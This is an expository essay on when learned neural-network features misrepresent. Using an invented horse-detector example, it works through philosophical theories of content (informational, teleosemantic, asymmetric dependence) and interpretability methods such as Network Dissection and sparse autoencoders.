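# Misrepresentation and correct vague application in learned neural features

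## What it means for a feature to be wrong

In research on artificial neural networks, a feature is something inside a trained network, such as a single unit or a pattern across many units, that researchers treat as standing for something else, like a curve in an image, a dog's head, the Golden Gate Bridge, or a positive tone in text. Researchers usually name a feature after what activates it, so a unit that responds strongly to pictures of horses is called "horse". Most features also respond to things outside the name. The "horse" unit might respond to a cow in bad light, to a mule, or occasionally to the front of a lorry. Such a response could be a mistake by the network, or it could be correct and look like a mistake because the researcher misjudged what the unit stands for.

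Telling these apart is a job for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by finding the mechanisms inside it. Philosophers studying minds and brains faced the same puzzle earlier, when they asked how a physical state can be about anything and, if it can, how it can be wrong. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that interpretability researchers can borrow a good deal from that work, beginning with its vocabulary.

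### Features, vehicles and contents

An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values and outputs a score for each label on a fixed list. In between, the values pass through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation on that picture, from the numbers in the previous layer. Olah and colleagues, in a 2020 paper discussed in the philosophical post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, described edge and curve detectors in the early layers of such networks and detectors for floppy ears and wheels in the later ones.

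A language model takes in text split into words and pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Its features might stand for a place, a sentiment or the language of the passage. Single neurons often don't correspond to anything a researcher can name, so much of the work uses directions instead. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of many neurons, and its activation is the amount of that combination in the network's current state. Image classifiers have directions too. Both neurons and directions activate in degrees, so researchers who want a yes or a no pick a threshold and count the feature as firing when its activation passes it.

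The word "feature" has two conflicting uses. Olah and colleagues wrote that weights connect features to one another, which puts features inside the network, but in the same paper they wrote of neurons that recognise "dog related features", which puts features in the picture. Williams and colleagues trace this confusion to a failure to separate vehicle from content. The vehicle is the internal item that does the representing, here a neuron or a direction. The content is what the vehicle represents, such as a dog's head or the property of being furry. If "feature" refers only to the vehicle, researchers can ask separately which part of the network carries a given content and what content a given part carries.

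Only the second question bears on error. An activation of 4.2 is neither correct nor incorrect taken as a number. It becomes one or the other once the neuron has a content, because a content determines an extension, the set of cases to which it correctly applies. Misrepresentation is firing on a case outside that set. (Strictly, "horse" by itself is not true or false either. The firing has to amount to something like "there is a horse here", and Williams and colleagues, following the philosopher David Chalmers, note that talk of features tends to blur the difference between representing a kind of object and representing a whole fact.)

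With a language model, it can be hard even to say what a feature is being applied to. Suppose a direction fires on stories about stables and racecourses, and also on the sentence "she was the dark horse of the election". The second firing is an error if the direction represents the animal, but both firings may be correct if it represents the word "horse". Williams and colleagues list as an open question whether language models represent things in the world or only the statistical behaviour of words.

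An output can also be wrong only by the standards of the people who use the system, which is easy to confuse with misrepresentation. Steve, one of the two speakers in the online dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, gives the example of a classifier that labels a raccoon as a cat. The output is an error because the designers wanted the classifier to pick out cats, but it does not follow that anything inside the network misrepresents the raccoon. He makes the same point about language models, since one that continues a text with "the earth is flat" may be predicting that text rather well. Philosophers wanted an account on which a state could be wrong by its own standard, without an outside interpreter to supply one.

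### The disjunction problem

On a dark night Jones sees a cow and says, "There is a horse." Anyone would call this a mistake. The course notes *Representation and Normativity* use the case to present a difficulty that the philosopher Jerry Fodor made famous.

1. Start from the simple theory that a brain state represents whatever causes it.
2. Horses cause a certain state in Jones, so the state represents horses.
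3. Cows on dark nights also cause that state.
4. By the same theory, then, the state represents horses or cows on dark nights.
5. The animal outside is a cow on a dark night. The state is therefore correct, and Jones has made no mistake.

The difficulty is called the disjunction problem, after the "or" in step 4. In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, Fodor (1984) pointed out that if both S and T cause a state R, then R correlates better with "S or T" than with either alone. On a theory that defines a state's content as whatever it correlates with best, R therefore means "S or T", and every case that might have been an error counts as correct.

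In *Covariance II*, his chapter on Fodor, the philosopher Robert Cummins gives two answers to the objection that the link from cows to the "horse" state is too unreliable to count. First, the link becomes reliable when the circumstances are described in enough detail (this cow, this light, this distance). Second, some errors are systematic and therefore reliable, as when a person always mistakes shrews for mice.

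Many philosophers hold that nothing represents unless it can also misrepresent, because a state counts as the belief that today is sunny only if it would be false on a day without sun, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004). Smoke has a different kind of meaning. In an unspoiled forest it means fire, in the sense that where there is smoke there was fire, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses this as an example of meaning that leaves no room for falsity. If a network feature could never be wrong, it would be evidence of its causes in the same way, and calling its response to a cow a "mistake" would be a figure of speech.

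Fodor thought a causal theory of some kind was still the best hope for explaining content, and he did not offer the argument as a refutation. Some proposed repairs rely on normal conditions, and others on natural selection, learning or dependence between causal laws, but none has won general agreement.

### Four ways to cover many cases

Whether a feature's firing is an error depends on how broad the feature's content is. A single sign can cover many different things in several ways, and ordinary English has examples of each.

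"Animal" is a general concept: horses, cows and mice all fall under it, each as a full instance and for the same sort of reason. Breadth does not make a concept fuzzy. *Explaining vague language* (Égré and Spector, 2024) considers a language whose only two expressions for height are "taller than 185cm" and "shorter than 185cm", which would be very coarse but perfectly precise.

"Tall" is vague because it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. In Égré and Spector's example, a speaker can know Gloria's exact height and still be unsure whether she counts as tall.

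"Bank" is ambiguous between the edge of a river and a business that holds money, and a speaker normally intends one of the two. Someone who says there is a bank round the corner, meaning the business, is wrong if there is only a riverbank there.

"Horse or lorry" is disjunctive. It has one meaning, which a thing can satisfy by being a horse or by being a lorry. If a toll bridge charges extra for any horse or lorry, a keeper who charges a lorry has not mistaken it for a horse, and nobody needs to ask which sense of the rule he meant. Disjunction also differs from generality. Someone who has the concept of an animal can apply it to the first llama they meet because llamas share what other animals have in common, but a list of two items gives no basis for adding a third.

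A word can be used inconsistently without being vague. An earlier theory by Lipman held, roughly, that a language was vague if speakers sometimes used one word and sometimes another for the same observation. Égré and Spector object that a speaker might call squares "rectangles" half the time and "rhombuses" the other half, yet neither word is vague, since a square is a clear case of both. Something similar should hold for features. If a feature fires on some cows and misses others, it is erratic, but this alone is no evidence that its content is vague.

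### Units that respond to unrelated things

Polysemanticity is the nearest thing to ambiguity in a neural network. Researchers call a unit polysemantic when it responds to several apparently unrelated concepts, such as horses and lorries. This definition concerns only the unit's responses, so it leaves open whether the unit has several contents or has one content and sometimes activates in error. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* gives an example of the second possibility. A network that cleans up noisy images receives a picture of a cow at night, its horse vector activates, and it fills in the details of a horse. A researcher looking for a vector that activates only on horses would reject this one as polysemantic, even though, by hypothesis, it represents horses and the network has made a mistake.

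Many researchers suspect that networks often store features in superposition. A layer has a limited number of neurons, and the network may perform better if it represents more features than that. It can do so by giving each feature its own direction and making these directions nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular to one another. This causes interference, in which an active feature also slightly activates its neighbours for reasons unrelated to their own content. A "horse" direction could then respond to a lorry because the lorry direction lies close to it.

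Sparse autoencoders are used to separate such mixtures. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent, and researchers inspect and name latents much as they once did neurons. The results depend partly on the experimenter's choices. One dictionary might have a single latent for horses and mules, while another might have a separate latent for each, an effect known as feature splitting. Williams and colleagues report that the field has no principled basis for choosing between finer and coarser dictionaries, and they doubt that a single correct one exists. If they are right, a latent firing on a mule might look odd in one dictionary and ordinary in another.

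### An invented example

In a made-up example, a researcher studying an image classifier finds a direction whose strongest activations all come from pictures of horses. She labels it "horse", sets a fairly low threshold and runs 10,000 test images through the network.

| Images | Number | Firings | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear horses | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| Cows at dusk | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Mules and other near-horses | 50 | 40 (at about half strength) | 80% |
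| Lorry fronts | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Everything else | 9,600 | 0 | 0% |

The direction fires 280 times, and 90 of those firings, nearly a third, come from something other than a clear horse.

The disjunction problem arises with these figures. "Horse" accounts for 190 of the 280 firings, or 68%. "Horse or cow at dusk" accounts for 220. Adding near-horses brings the total to 260, and adding lorry fronts brings it to all 280. This longer description also covers 120 images on which the direction did not fire, 80 of them lorries. But one can make Cummins's move and narrow it to the particular sort of lorry fronts that set the direction off, and enough narrowing of this kind makes the fit perfect and leaves no errors.

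There are five ways to read the 90 unexpected firings. The table gives one possible content for each and counts the 280 firings accordingly.

| Reading | Content | Correct | Borderline | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | horse, strictly | 190 | 0 | 90 |
| Broad content | hoofed animal | 260 | 0 | 20 |
| Vague content | horse, with no sharp edge | 190 | 40 | 50 |
| Second content | horse and, separately, lorry front | 210 | 0 | 70 |
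| Wrong label | long pale shape with a dark spot on each side | up to 280 | 0 | possibly none |

Suppose someone wants to use the direction as a detector to find horses in a large photograph archive. If the archive resembles the test set, about 68% of the detections will be clear horses, whichever reading is right. But the readings imply different things about what the user should repair and how the detector will perform on different kinds of pictures.

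If the 90 firings are model errors, the direction is an imperfect horse detector. The user can keep the label and study when the detector fails. Dusk is an obvious possible cause, so brightening the images or checking alarms from dark ones by hand might remove many of the false alarms. The user should also study why the direction missed the 10 clear horses.

If the direction's content is broad, there is much less to repair. A direction for hoofed animals is correct when it fires on a cow, and a user who needs horses has to add a second test to tell them from cows. But this reading also has to be checked against the images where the direction did not fire, which is easy to forget. If those other 9,600 images include cows in daylight, the direction missed every one of those cows, and "hoofed animal" starts to look like a poor description of its content.

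On the vague reading, the 40 near-horses are neither successes nor false alarms, and closer inspection of the mules will not change that. An audit of the detector should therefore report them separately. The user has to decide where to draw the line for a given purpose. Raising the threshold above half strength would exclude all 40, which suits a riding school but may not suit a vet. If the feature's content is vague, one would expect it to activate at half strength on a mule, but a weak activation can have other causes, and a strictly biological concept of a horse would exclude mules outright.

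If the direction represents lorries as well as horses, users cannot tell from its firing alone which one the picture contains. They need a further signal, perhaps from a feature for wheels or a sparse autoencoder that splits the direction in two. Retraining the network to stop its "mistakes" on lorries would be misguided, and switching the direction off to suppress horses could damage the recognition of lorries. But 20 firings in 100 would make the direction a poor lorry detector, and interference from a neighbouring direction would explain that figure at least as well.

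A feature labelled "horse" that also activates on lorries may be correctly detecting a shape every time, in which case the researcher chose the wrong label. A horse's face is a long shape with a dark eye on either side, and some lorries have a tall, pale cab between two dark lamps. The remedy would then be to rename the feature and test the new label on pictures that have the shape but no animal, such as a wardrobe with two dark knobs. Until then, the feature is useful for finding horses only while most things of that shape are horses.

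Firing on lorries can cause more trouble in a different setting. If the detector runs on a road camera that records 100 horses and 10,000 lorry fronts, and the rates in the test set hold, it will fire on 95 horses and 2,000 lorries, so fewer than one alarm in twenty will be a horse. The readings also differ on whether the 20% rate would hold. If the direction responds to a shape, the rate will depend on the design of the lorries on that road. If interference causes the firing, the rate will depend on what else the network detects in the scene.

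The 90 firings need not all have the same explanation. The firings on cows might be errors, those on mules borderline cases, and those on lorries due to a second content that the direction also represents. In that case, only 30 of the 90 firings are errors.

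## Content as what the feature responds to

On the informational view, a feature represents whatever it carries information about. A direction that fires mostly on horses represents horses, because its firing is good evidence that there is a horse in the picture.

The view has several advantages. A researcher can apply it with only a set of labelled images and the network's activations on them. She doesn't need to know how the network was trained, so she can apply it to a network downloaded without its training data. She can also apply it to a single unit in a middle layer before anyone knows how later layers use that unit. Most researchers who name features already work this way. In *Use and usability*, a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) add that there would be little point in treating a state as a representation of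 something it carried no information about.

### From indicators to feature labels

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the view its best-known form in 1981. A fuel gauge indicates how much petrol is in a tank because the needle's position depends on the petrol level, and Dretske thought that the contents of mental states derive from this kind of indication. By his strict standard, a signal carries the information that there is a horse only if, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, the probability of a horse is 1. The direction in the invented example fails this standard because it often fires on things other than horses. Like the meaning of smoke in a forest, information in this strict sense cannot be false, so Dretske tried to explain error through learning.

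Machine-learning researchers use a looser standard, under which a feature can carry more or less information about something. The quickest way to label a feature is to collect the images or passages that activate it most strongly and look for what they share. To build a probe, a researcher instead starts with a concept, gathers examples and counterexamples of it, and trains a small classifier to tell them apart using the network's activations. If the classifier is linear, it yields a direction in activation space. *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* (Räz, 2022) discusses one such method, TCAV, in which users can define almost any concept by supplying examples of it.

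Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the labelling of single units in image networks. They assembled Broden, a collection of images labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, with concepts such as objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit, they marked the image areas where its activation was in its top 0.5% across all images. They then scored how well these areas matched those of each concept using intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area that the unit and the concept share by the area that at least one of them covers. They labelled each unit with the concept that had the highest IoU, if it exceeded 0.04.

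Human raters checked the labels for AlexNet, an early image classifier. They accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written labels for units in the last convolutional layer that people could already interpret. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, because Broden had few suitable names for the simple patterns there.

Bau and colleagues also rotated the last of these layers, so that each new unit was a fixed mixture of the old ones. The rotated layer carries the same information, and a network adjusted to match it classifies every image exactly as before. But the number of distinct concepts that matched at least one unit fell by 80%. So anyone who defines content by information has to specify which unit or direction the information is in.

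A threshold of 0.04 is low, since a unit's area and a concept's area of the same size reach that IoU when they share only about 8% of each. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds left the ranking of networks unchanged, which supports their comparisons between networks but not the individual labels. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, finds no explanation for the choice of 0.04 and notes that even the best example units reach an IoU of only 30%. Some of this shortfall probably comes from comparing a coarse activation map with a finely drawn outline. Räz also worries that even the best label on a fixed list may be a poor one. Looking at the images doesn't fully solve this, because a region that shows a plane also shows a tube with wings.

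### Scoring the horse direction

For simplicity, the invented example counts whole images instead of pixels. The feature fires on 280 images and the label "horse" covers 200, with 190 in common. Precision, the share of firings that fall under the label, is 190/280, or 68%. Recall, the share of cases under the label on which the feature fires, is 190/200, or 95%. The intersection over union (IoU) is 190/(280 + 200 − 190), or 66%.

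Mutual information measures how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With F for whether the feature fires and L for whether the label applies,

I(F; L) = H(F) − H(F | L).

H(F) is the uncertainty about whether the feature fires before anyone knows whether the label applies, and H(F | L) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the feature fires with probability p, then H(F) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Here p is 0.028 and H(F) is 0.184 bits. Learning whether the picture shows a clear horse reduces this uncertainty by 0.105 bits.

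| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 68% | 95% | 66% | 0.105 bits |
| Horse or dusk cow | 79% | 88% | 71% | 0.118 bits |
| Horse, dusk cow or near-horse | 93% | 87% | 81% | 0.147 bits |
| Horse, dusk cow, near-horse or lorry front | 100% | 70% | 70% | 0.149 bits |

A researcher who picks the label with the highest IoU will choose "horse, dusk cow or near-horse", and under that label the 30 firings on dusk cows are correct.

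This follows from how IoU is calculated. Suppose the current label has an IoU of J, and the researcher considers adding a separate group of images on which the feature fires at rate r. The images in the group that make the feature fire are already counted in the denominator, and adding the group counts them in the numerator too. The other images in the group are added only to the denominator. The IoU therefore rises exactly when r/(1 − r) exceeds J. For "horse", J is 0.66, so adding any group with a firing rate above about 40% improves the score. J can never exceed 1, so adding a group with a rate above 50% always improves it, however odd or rare the group is. By this measure, a feature can make occasional errors, but it can't be wrong more often than not about any kind of thing that the available labels pick out.

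That is a serious restriction if systematic error is possible. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, gives colour as a possible case. If nothing is really coloured, our experiences of colour are all mistaken in the same way. She argues that theories like Dretske's and Fodor's have difficulty allowing for this.

The lorries differ because the direction fires on only 20% of them. Adding them lowers the IoU from 81% to 70%, so firings on lorries still count as errors by that measure. But it slightly raises mutual information, from 0.147 to 0.149 bits, so by that measure the same firings in the same network count as correct. Mutual information also always gives "horse" and "no horse" the same score, since anyone who knows whether one applies knows whether the other does. Someone has to decide that firing means "yes" before the information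 amounts to a claim that could be false.

Fit measures can still rule labels out. With 600 hoofed animals in daylight among the other 9,600 images, "hoofed animal" has an IoU of only 28%. But the label that fits best is then a list that includes cows at dusk and excludes cows at noon, which few people would call a broad concept.

Some real neurons activate outside their labels far more than the horse direction does. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, studied 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of a scene classifier. Neuron 43, labelled "central reservation" after the strip between the two sides of a road, activated on 95.5% of images that showed one and 85.0% of images that didn't. Counting only activations above 40% of the neuron's maximum reduced the second figure to 19.7%. Combining neurons also helped. One "skyscraper" neuron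 activated on 54.9% of images without a skyscraper, but it and two others activated together on only 29.1% of those images and on 95.4% of images with a skyscraper.

Dalal and colleagues propose giving users such figures as error margins. For a "buffet" neuron, the figure is 12.4%, which is the share of images without a buffet that activate it. They conclude that at most about 12.4% of the neuron's detections are wrong. But if buffets are as rare as the horses on the road camera, about one image in a hundred, more than nine in ten of its detections will be wrong. These detections are also errors only relative to the label. Dalal and colleagues expect single neurons to respond to various things, because the network may spread its information over groups of neurons.

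### Explanations built with "or"

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, deliberately put disjunctions into the labels. They extended Network Dissection so that a label could join several concepts with AND, OR and NOT, and applied it to the 512 units in the final convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 scene classifier. They couldn't try every formula built from the 1,105 basic concepts, so they repeatedly extended the ten highest-scoring formulas with further concepts and kept the ten best results, until the formulas contained up to ten concepts. For one unit, "water" scored 0.14, "water or river" 0.15, and "(water or river) and not blue" 0.16.

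A search of this kind can miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) describes a method that is guaranteed to find it, by separating the parts of the image that belong to one concept from those that several concepts share. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) applies the same kind of scoring to chosen ranges of activation instead of only the highest.

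The longer formulas raised Mu and Andreas's mean IoU from 0.059 to 0.099, a gain of 68%. For example, Network Dissection had labelled unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula with three concepts reached 0.12, and one with ten reached 0.17. The longest formula included pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, and Mu and Andreas concluded that the unit detects sports fields in general, with that one exception. When the unit fires on a tennis court, it is wrong under the label "bullring" but correct under the new one.

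A long disjunction can also join unrelated things, so Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand. They judged that 88 of them (69%) had learned a meaningful combination and that the other 40 fired for at least some unrelated concepts. In 50 of the 88, the words in the formula were related, for example by all having to do with bathrooms. In 28, the words seemed unrelated, but the things they name look alike. The unit described as "cradle or autobus or fire escape", for example, detected vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. The other 10 detected a narrower version of a concept, such as water that isn't blue.

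A coherent disjunction and a disjunction of unrelated items can have the same IoU, so the distinction depended instead on whether a person could see what the items had in common. Once someone has noticed that the items share rails, they can predict that the unit will fire on a cattle grid, and test that prediction.

Even the ten-concept formulas left most of the units' behaviour unexplained. Mu and Andreas suggest that this may be due to noise, misclassification by the neurons or concepts missing from Broden, but the scores don't show which. A good fit also doesn't mean that the network is performing well. In the scene classifier, units with a higher IoU tended to be active when the network was more accurate (a correlation of 0.31). In a second network, which classified whether one sentence followed from another, the correlation was −0.60. The neurons in that network that were best described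 by short formulas often responded to crude cues, such as the word "man" appearing in one sentence but not the other.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, go further and define a concept as a set of data points. The inputs that activate a sparse-autoencoder latent therefore form a concept, and interpreting the latent means finding a human concept that matches this set. They measure the mismatch by counting the inputs that fall under the human concept but don't activate the latent, plus those that activate the latent but don't fall under the concept. For the horse direction, that gives 10 + 90 = 100 mismatches for "horse" and 40 + 20 = 60 for "horse, dusk cow or near-horse".

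They also prove when a match is possible. A latent in a standard sparse autoencoder fires on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activations, so it can pick out exactly the horses only if such a boundary separates all the horses from everything else. A combination of latents, which counts as active when all of them fire, can exclude cows on several sides of the horses. But if the activations for a cow at dusk lie in the middle of those for horses, no such combination can include all the horses and leave out the cow.

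This could explain why a latent fires on a cow seen at dusk, but it doesn't make the firing an error, because no firing can be wrong relative to the set of inputs that make the latent fire. Zhang and colleagues apply similar reasoning to polysemanticity, which they regard as relative to human vocabulary. A latent that fires on both tigers and cars has a single activation set that people happen to have no word for.

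### Why information alone leaves no room for error

Baker and colleagues compare two people, one of whom wears prism glasses that flip the image reaching her eyes. She reaches to the left for an object on her right. We would naturally say that her visual system misrepresents where the object is, yet its states carry as much information about the object's position as the other person's do.

Baker and colleagues sort ideas of representation into three levels. At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about. At Level 2, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or be in a format the system could use. At Level 3, the system must actually use the state. Level 1 has no principle for identifying misrepresentation. To illustrate this, they suppose that electrical outlets that look like faces produce the same activity in a face-selective area of the brain as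 real faces do. At Level 1, the area represents "face or face-like object" and is correct in both cases. The response to an outlet counts as an error only if we assume that the area has a task, such as identifying other people.

Level 1 also gives a state too many contents. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch next to a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, and a small piece of texture. Philosophers call a closely related difficulty the distality problem, which is to explain why a state represents a distant horse and not the light, or the pattern of pixels, through which the horse affects it. *Disjunction and distality* (Roche and Sober, 2019) examines 8 basic theories that define content purely by causes and probabilities, and 240 hybrids of them. Some can handle the disjunction problem and some the distality problem,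 but none can handle both. This is a reason to doubt that replacing IoU with a more sophisticated formula would be enough.

Comparing several networks doesn't help either. Researchers often do this by kernel alignment, which measures how closely the similarities between inputs in one network match those in another. Some have cited the growing alignment between large models as evidence that these models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reply that methods based on covariance can't resolve the disjunction problem. If two networks both treat a cow at dusk like a horse, they will align well on it, and the alignment won't show whether both are mistaken. Landau and Keren also cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations grows with the size of the models. When Gröger and colleagues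 controlled for this growth, many of the alignment effects disappeared. Similarly, a researcher who searches a larger dictionary for a latent that fits a given label is more likely to find one by chance.

### Attempts to bring error back

Dretske answered that a state's content comes from the information it carried while the system was learning. If someone acquires the "horse" state by seeing horses in good light, and a cow triggers it years later, the state misrepresents the cow as a horse. In the philosopher Stephen Stich's summary of Dretske's later work, a state acquires the function of indicating something when it comes to control behaviour because it indicates that thing. This account goes beyond information towards theories that rely on a history of selection.

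Networks suit the proposal better than people do in one respect, because training has a definite end and the data may still exist. But if the training images include no cows at dusk, "horse" and "horse or dusk cow" cover the same training images, so they tie on every measure of fit. Fodor made a similar objection in 1984. If a cow at dusk had appeared during learning, it would have set off the state, so the learner had acquired a response to both horses and dusk cows. If the training images do include dusk cows, and the direction fired on 60% of them, "horse or dusk cow" fits better than "horse", as it did on the test images. *Naturalizing Semantics* also argues that Dretske's appeal to learning does not show that misrepresentation is possible.

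Another proposal counts only what the feature responds to under ideal conditions, such as bright light and a clear view. This excludes the cow at dusk. But ideal conditions have to be defined without mentioning horses, since "conditions in which only horses set it off" would assume that the feature represents horses. Bright light can't be ideal for every feature, because one that detects headlamps at night needs the dark. The horse feature may also have responded to the mules and lorries in bright light, in which case the proposal would still count them as part of its content.

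Fodor published his own solution, which he called asymmetric dependence, in 1987 and refined it in 1990, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Both horses and cows seen at dusk set off the state, but the cows do so only because horses do. If horses stopped setting it off, the cows would stop too, but horses would still set it off if the cows stopped. On this account, the state means "horse", and its response to a cow is an error.

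A researcher could test a network for the asymmetric dependence Fodor requires, which no fit score measures. She could retrain the network until the direction no longer responded to dusk cows, and then check its response to horses. Starting again from the original network, she could remove the response to horses and check the response to dusk cows. Suppose that cutting the rate for dusk cows from 60% to 5% leaves the rate for horses at 92%, while cutting the rate for horses from 95% to 5% lowers the rate for dusk cows to 4%. The response to dusk cows then depends on the response to horses, but not the reverse. If the rate for lorries stays at 20% when the response to horses is removed, the response to lorries doesn't depend on the response to horses and may point to a second content.

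But the result may depend on how she retrains the network. In *Covariance II*, Cummins points out that shrews set off the "mouse" state because they look like mice. Shrews might stop setting it off because they no longer looked like mice, or because looking like a mouse no longer had any effect, in which case mice would stop setting it off too. Dusk cows presumably set off the horse direction because they have a horse-like outline. Retraining might teach the network to check for horns, in which case horses would still set off the direction, or to ignore the outline, in which case they wouldn't. Horses themselves may set off the direction only because of their outline. If so, the same test favours "horse-like outline" over "horse" as the content, and since a dusk cow has that outline, its setting off the direction would again not be an error.

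Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, define error relative to a decoder, a procedure that extracts a signal from an internal state. Let h be the internal state that an input x produces, d(h) the signal the decoder extracts from h, and t(x) the true signal for x. The state h represents d(h), and it misrepresents when d(h) differs from t(x). They require the decoder to be right about at least two inputs with different true signals, which excludes a decoder that always gives the same answer. In their example, a person looks at a rope and reports a snake. The report acts as the decoder, so d(h) is "snake" and t(x) is "rope".

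Suppose the decoder reports "horse" whenever the horse direction fires, and t(x) records whether the image shows a clear horse. There are then 90 false alarms and 10 missed horses, for a total of 100 misrepresentations. If we change both the decoder's report and t(x) to "horse, dusk cow or near-horse", the total falls to 60, even though nothing inside the network has changed. The 30 dusk cows that set off the direction no longer count as errors, but the 20 that failed to set it off now do.

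The definition helps state exactly which error an experiment measures, but it doesn't specify which decoder or true signal to use. Causal theories of content were supposed to explain content without such choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts thoughts with the sign "%", which has its meaning only because people agreed on it. A feature whose content depends on an experimenter's choice of decoder seems more like "%" than like a thought.

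Experiments by Onoo and colleagues bear on how many internal states can carry the same content. Their decoder searched for an input whose activations matched a given internal state. In the lower and middle layers of VGG19, an image classifier, it recovered images accurately even after heavy noise had changed the activations. One image therefore corresponds to a large region of possible states, though the size of that region again depends on the decoder.

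Choosing a decoder adds an assumption of the kind that Baker and colleagues place at Level 2. They point out that nothing at Level 2 can settle disagreements about which tasks or decoders are right. A decoder can also read "horse" from a direction that the rest of the network doesn't use.

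## Content as what training selected the feature for

The function of a heart is to pump blood, and the thumping noise it makes is a by-product. A heart that stops pumping still has that function but is failing at it. Teleosemantics, the family of theories in which a state's function determines its content, treats representation the same way. If a state in a brain or a network has the function of marking the presence of horses, it misrepresents when it fails at that function.

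*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts informational theories, which rely more on what a state correlates with in its current environment, with teleological theories, which rely on correlations in the environment where the system evolved or, possibly, learned. On a teleological theory, the training images would be much stronger evidence of what the horse direction represents than the 10,000 test images.

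### How a thing comes to have a function

On the most common account, an item's function is whatever items of its type did in the past that explains why they persisted. In the philosopher Karen Neander's 1991 version for physiology, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an organ's function is what organs of that type did that helped an organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and so caused natural selection to favour the genes for those organs. The relevant past has to be fairly recent, or a penguin's flippers would still have the function of flight. "Malfunction" in this sense means a departure from what explains the organ's history, and it doesn't imply anything about what anyone ought to do.

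Ruth Millikan built a theory of content on such functions in 1984. On her theory, a signal's content is what had to be true in the world, on past occasions when the signal benefited whatever responds to it, for the benefit to come about in the usual way. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger and wasted energy when there wasn't, so the slap means danger. A beaver that slaps at a drifting log misrepresents the log, even if most slaps are false alarms.

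Fit measures can't easily allow for frequent misrepresentation. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that prey animals may often misrepresent a predator as present, because a false alarm harms them far less than a missed predator. Suppose a missed predator reduces an animal's fitness by 20 units and a needless flight reduces it by 1. If one alarm in ten is genuine, ten alarms save 20 units and lose 9, so selection favours the alarm even though it is wrong nine times in ten.

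Functions don't require genes, which networks lack. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, calls an output's function "stabilised" if producing that output contributed systematically to evolutionary success, to an organism's staying alive, or, through learning, to the system's disposition to produce it again. Of these three, learning is the one that applies to a network. In one of Shea's examples, a person learns to press a certain key when a certain image appears because doing so has earned points. The points explain why the habit exists, whatever role evolution played. Shea also counts deliberate design as a source of functions, but sets it aside when explaining where content ultimately comes from, because a designer's intentions already have content.

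### What selection means under gradient descent

In the dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, John Wentworth and Steve Petersen apply the idea to activation vectors. If training optimised a vector to fire exactly when horses are present, the vector would represent horses, even if the optimisation was imperfect and the vector sometimes fires when there is no horse. Wentworth concludes that researchers taking this approach have to study the selection pressures in training as well as what the finished network does. He isn't sure the approach is right, but he values it because it at least addresses misrepresentation, which correlations alone don't.

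The dialogue leaves open how training could select a single vector. Most networks learn by gradient descent, which uses a loss, a number that is high when the network's output on a training example is bad. At each step the algorithm calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Changes that lower the loss accumulate in one network, without a population of rival networks competing to survive. Whether to call this "selection" is partly a choice of words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Justin Garson argues that keeping some things and losing others counts as selection, even if nothing makes copies of itself.

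Take the weights w that feed the horse feature, and write a(x) for the feature's activation on an image x. Let g(x) be the rate at which the loss on x would fall if the activation rose. The change in the weights at one step is then

Δw = η Σ g(x) · ∂a(x)/∂w,

where the sum runs over the training images used at that step and η is a small number that sets the step size. An image on which firing helps has a positive g and moves the weights towards more firing on that image. An image on which firing does harm moves them the other way, and one on which it makes no difference contributes nothing.

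But the network applies the same weights to every image, so changing them for one image alters the activation on others. Suppose the feature is a weighted sum of two signals from the layer below, one for a horse-like outline and one for a mane. Both signals are 1 for a clear horse. For a cow at dusk, the outline signal is 1 and the mane signal is 0. With η = 0.1 and g = 1, training on one clear horse image adds 0.1 to each weight. This raises the activation by 0.2 on clear horses and by 0.1 on dusk cows, even if the training data contain no dusk cows. Like the heart's thump, the increase on dusk cows is a side effect of the useful change and did nothing to lower the loss.

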